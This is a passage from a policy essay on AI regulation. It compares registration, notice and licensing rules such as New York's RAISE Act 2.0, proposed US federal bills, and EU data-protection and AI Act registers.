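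Some members of Congress want to write approval into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim says this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The third proposal is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which relied on audits and transparency reports when it was introduced in July.

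Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, moved from proposing transparency to proposing a power to block models in about five months, without any federal register to learn from. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the first version, has not formally signed on to the new one, so the stronger bill may have narrower support.

Just Security argues that without broader safety regulation in place before a crisis, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives, which leave the public and industry guessing about the threat. A law that required developers to report flaws like the one in Anthropic's safeguards, and gave officials a graded set of responses, might have spared hundreds of companies the sudden loss of a product they were using, although a notification rule would not have fixed the flaw itself.

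### New York's second bill

When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, the office of its sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, announced that it "sets a new floor for AI safety" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, to build on the first.

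The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A laboratory that spent $400 million a year and sold nothing would qualify in its third year, but the current act's revenue test would never require it to register. Covered developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant rise in a model's risk or in their ability to automate research.

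Other parts of the bill go well beyond notice. State-licensed examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York.

As StateScoop describes the bill, a developer could still train and release models without the state's permission, so it is not a licensing law. The state would license only the examiners. But an official who can cap a company's computing power has much of a licensing authority's influence, and would need to know far more about the company than its address and owners.

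Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that public concern, recent incidents and the lack of federal policy had strengthened the case for the bill. The register cannot have contributed, because DIGIT did not open the registration portal until 10 November, after the sponsors had introduced the bill. But the first act did give the legislature an existing office that could take on new powers, and definitions to amend. Hadfield and colleagues had predicted that a registry would help later rules in this way, although the New York office had barely begun hiring.

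The bill's prospects are uncertain. New York's legislative term expires at the end of the year, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. In 2025, Hochul signed the first act only after negotiating changes to it.

### Why Europe stopped collecting data-processing notices

Data protection law has moved away from requiring permission over the past fifty years. Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national law of its kind, required a permit for each computerised file of personal data. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive relied mainly on notice. Before processing personal data by computer, an organisation had to tell the national authority its identity, its purpose, the kinds of data and people involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU and, in general terms, its security measures. Authorities kept a public register of these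 notices and checked any processing that posed specific risks before it began. Member states could simplify the duty or exempt some organisations.

Registration had made sense when few organisations owned a computer. By the 2010s a dentist with appointment software and a broker selling millions of consumer profiles might both have to file, and their forms could look much alike. More than 400,000 organisations were on the British register by 2016. Spending ten minutes on each entry would have taken about 67,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 40 people.

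In 2012 the European Commission put the cost of notification to businesses at €130 million a year. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, abolished the general duty. Its preamble explains that the duty imposed administrative and financial burdens but did not always improve the protection of personal data. In its place, the GDPR uses more selective duties:

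- Organisations keep their own records of processing and show them to the authority on request, with some exceptions for small firms.
- They assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people at high risk.
- If an assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the authority before starting. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond.
- They report most data breaches to the authority within 72 hours.

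So the EU dropped the duty to give notice of routine activity, which had applied to almost everyone. It kept notice for risky plans and accidents, and made the duties in those cases stronger. The GDPR also introduced fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so the reform did not turn data protection into a light regime.

Notification fees paid for Britain's regulator, so the government had a reason to keep part of the old system. In 2018 it replaced the notice with an annual charge of £40 to £2,900, depending mostly on an organisation's size, and the regulator still publishes a register of those who pay. New York also makes registered developers pay for the office that oversees them, which could give the state a reason to keep the register even if nobody finds the entries useful.

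A register of frontier developers is far smaller than the European register, which was too large to manage. A much broader rule could create the same problem. For instance, the proposed federal AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would cover models small enough for many university groups to train.

### A register of exemptions survives

The EU nearly dropped another notification duty in 2026. Its AI Act places heavy requirements on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. A tool that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but the Act required it to register the system in a public EU database, state which exemption it relied on and briefly summarise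 its reasons.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority that asked. The Commission thought registration was disproportionate for systems that were not high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities replied that dropping the duty would tempt providers to claim the exemption too freely.

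The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the duty, and it remained in the amended Act, which took effect in July 2026. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well providers comply.

The Commission's proposal followed the GDPR's approach of keeping records in-house and supplying them on request. That works if the authority knows whom to ask. While a regulator can assume that a hospital processes patient data, it has no way to guess that a software firm has decided its recruitment tool is exempt. New York City's law on hiring software has this weakness. By contrast, officials can see from an entry in the EU database that a provider is claiming the exemption.

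### Too late, too much or cheap evidence?

The strongest case for licensing concerns irreversible harm. Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable quickly after Commerce's letter because they ran on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, or thieves had copied them, the letter would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues made much the same argument for licensing in 2023. Defenders of notice can answer that a declaration filed before training gives officials weeks to intervene. But this helps only if the authority has the power to stop a release.

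Supporters of licensing also argue that notice gives false comfort. US chemicals law supports their argument, since Congress left a weak system largely in place for forty years. The record on AI looks better so far, because legislators proposed much stricter rules within a year of the first laws. But it is hard to tell when a milder law has kept a stricter one from passing. Lawmakers in New York and California, for example, dropped outside evaluation from their bills and kept transparency. Industry might otherwise have blocked both bills, or sponsors who could not settle for disclosure might have held out for more.

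Opponents of new rules say that registers burden firms and invite government control. The data-protection register did burden firms, mainly because so many organisations had to file. Whether registers invite control is harder to assess. China's filing system came to include approval, but the United States imposed approval on Anthropic without a register, so having no register offers little protection. A list of developers does make later control easier. Supporters of a floor see that as an advantage, and the disagreement is about whether to trust the government that will hold the list.

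Ben Lorica, a data scientist who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, would rather use existing laws to govern what AI does in each industry. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria for letting a company use an internal model to build its successor, and who would decide whether a model had met them. These are good questions about licensing, but they matter much less for a notification rule, because officials can ask a company how it uses a model without first agreeing on what is safe. Existing sector laws offer little help with a model that no customer uses, since a bank regulator, for example, has no reason to look at a laboratory's internal research.

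Defenders of notice reply to both camps that it produces evidence with little burden while nobody knows what the right rules are. Ziosi and colleagues make much the same case for California's law. The argument is sensible, but the events of 2026 give it little support so far. The incidents that moved legislators became public through company announcements and a misdirected email to an Australian agency. There is no public sign that the confidential summaries developers send to California have influenced anyone.

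Snyder told StateScoop that regulators and the public learn about AI risks largely from what companies choose to disclose and from employees who speak up, who sometimes lose their careers for it. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information. He proposes independent examiners with legal powers. Examiners would cost more than a form, but they would make the forms more useful, since a company that expects an examiner to check its declaration has more reason to get it right.

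### Which notice rules grew and which disappeared?

The table compares six notification rules. The last column gives the factor that seems to have mattered most in each case.

| Rule | What happened | Who filed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European telecoms notice | Lasted; some states dropped it | Network and service providers | EU law forbids member states to require more for entry |
| Clinical trial registration | Lasted and expanded to cover results | Trial sponsors worldwide | Journals, researchers and campaigners rely on it |
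| US notice for new chemicals | Became approval in 2016 | Chemical makers and importers | Congress changed the law |
| Chinese algorithm filing | Lasted; generative AI also needs review before launch | Influential online services | The regulator already had power to keep services offline |
| EU data-processing notice | Abolished in 2018 | Most organisations with a computer | Too many similar notices, too little benefit |
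| US reports on large training runs | Ended in 2025 before the permanent rule was final | At most 15 companies | A new president revoked the order behind it |

Six cases cannot prove a general rule, and these differ in much besides notification. Still, they suggest that a rule's survival depends less on how useful its declarations are than one might expect. The reports on training runs would have been among the most informative of the six, but because they rested on an executive order, one signature was enough to end them. Europe's data-processing notices were far less useful, yet removing them took six years from the Commission's proposal because they rested on legislation.

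It also helps a rule last if people outside the authority use the information filed under it. Researchers and patients' groups complain when sponsors neglect a trial registry, and journals would have trouble enforcing their own policy without the registry. By contrast, few people outside government needed to look up a dentist's data-processing notice. A confidential register has no outside users to defend it, so it depends on officials to explain why it is worth keeping.

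Notification duties grew into approval requirements only where a regulator could already refuse approval or a legislature was willing to give it that power. Public alarm helped bring about the New York and federal proposals of 2026. A register was neither necessary nor sufficient for the move to approval, but where one exists, it can affect how well a stricter rule works at the start. In June, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on a company it knew well. If the same flaw had turned up in a model from a developer unknown to officials, they would first have had to find out whom to contact.

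By these measures, New York's register has a fair chance of lasting. It rests on a statute, its costs fall on a few rich companies, and its four-item form is easy to manage. The greatest threat is probably still a federal law that would override it, although the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.
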